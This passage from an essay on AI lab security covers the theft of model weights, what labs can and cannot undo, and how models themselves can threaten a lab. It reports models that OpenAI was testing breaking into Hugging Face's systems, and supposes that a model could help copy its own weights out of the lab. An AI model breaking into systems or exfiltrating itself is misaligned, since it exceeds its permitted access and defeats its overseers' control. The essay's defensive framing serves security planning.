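The lead may fade more slowly, however, if the stolen model can help build its successor. Thiergart and colleagues expect labs to need SL5 most when they come close to automating AI research completely, because a model's main value may then lie in the work it does inside the lab. A thief with enough chips could use the stolen model the same way and still benefit after it was out of date. Games have no real parallel, because someone who stole the code of Half-Life 2 could learn from it but could not use it to automate the development of a better game.

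A rival's equally capable model might also be less dangerous than a stolen one. If the rival sells access through an API, it can refuse some requests, watch for misuse and close accounts. It can do none of that if it publishes the weights, so how much less a theft matters once a rival catches up depends partly on how that rival releases its model.

### What a company can undo

Some losses have a simple remedy. A company can cancel a stolen login or session token, change a password and issue new keys. If stolen source code reveals a flaw, it can release an update that repairs it. These fixes work only if everyone adopts them. Criminals could still use Nvidia's expired certificates because Windows didn't always reject them.

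Copies are harder to deal with. A company can ask websites to take down stolen files, which makes them harder for casual searchers to find, but this doesn't remove copies that people have already saved.

Games have an advantage here because the studio eventually sells something better than what leaked. A buyer in 2004 had little reason to prefer a broken build to the finished Half-Life 2. A studio can also keep part of a game on its own servers, where a stolen build can't use it.

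Stolen weights are the finished product. The lab can't update a copy on somebody else's computer, and the copy works without contacting the lab. RAND described at least one, and arguably two, earlier leaks of leading models as irreversible, citing reports on LLaMA and Mistral's Miqu. Encryption helps only if the weights were encrypted before the theft and the thief doesn't also get the key.

Brown and colleagues suggest hiding a watermark in a model's weights, a pattern that lets the owner recognise the model later. In their tests, this was effective and took few resources. A watermark could help a lab prove that a website was offering its stolen model, or work out which partner's copy had leaked. It wouldn't recover the stolen copy, and it would be of little use against a government that never gave outsiders access to the model.

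Leaked knowledge is even harder to recover. Once a competitor's engineers understand a training technique, the lab can only hope to find a better one. A court can forbid a company to use a stolen trade secret, but someone first has to show where the company got the idea, and a government that has the secret is unlikely to obey such an order.

If someone stole a model that is good at hacking, the lab's most useful response might be to help fix other people's software. It could tell software makers which flaws the model finds most easily and help them fix those first. To do that, the lab would have to admit the theft quickly. If it stayed silent, as OpenAI did about the 2023 intrusion into its staff forum, outsiders would remain exposed for as long as the silence lasted.

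### When the model breaks in

In July 2026, OpenAI said that models it was testing internally, one of them unreleased, had compromised the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI later said it had deactivated and encrypted the unreleased model.

A game file does nothing until somebody opens it, so the studios only had to keep people away from their files. A lab has to keep intruders out and also stop its models from getting into places they shouldn't, including other companies' systems. In principle, a model could even help copy its own weights out of the lab.

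Much of the protection against a thief also works against a misbehaving model. An account with few permissions is less useful to either, and a limit on outgoing data works regardless of who is trying to send it. Thiergart and colleagues treat a misbehaving model as a kind of insider threat, and say that the defences against it overlap substantially with those against states. But the first version of their standard has no measures specifically for such models, so it doesn't yet show how far the overlap goes.

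The comparison with a human insider is useful but imperfect. A lab can interview an employee, check their past and limit their working hours, but it can't do quite the same with thousands of copies of one model, which may all share the same fault and work through the night. However, it has more control over the copies than any employer has over its staff, because it can record everything they write and switch them all off at once.

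Models with wide access can also accidentally help a human intruder. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that an internal coding assistant able to read much of a company's code might reveal information to someone who isn't allowed to see it. The Electronic Arts hackers had to get into the network and look for the source code themselves, but in a lab with such an assistant, an intruder using an employee's login might just ask it where something is kept.

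This also weakens the distinction between query access and copy theft. Somebody who can only chat with a model can't reach its weights that way, but somebody who can instruct an agent may be able to use the agent's permissions. *Closing the AI Security Gap* counts models with access to training and deployment systems among the most dangerous a lab can have. A lab would have to limit what those agents can reach as strictly as it limits who can use them.
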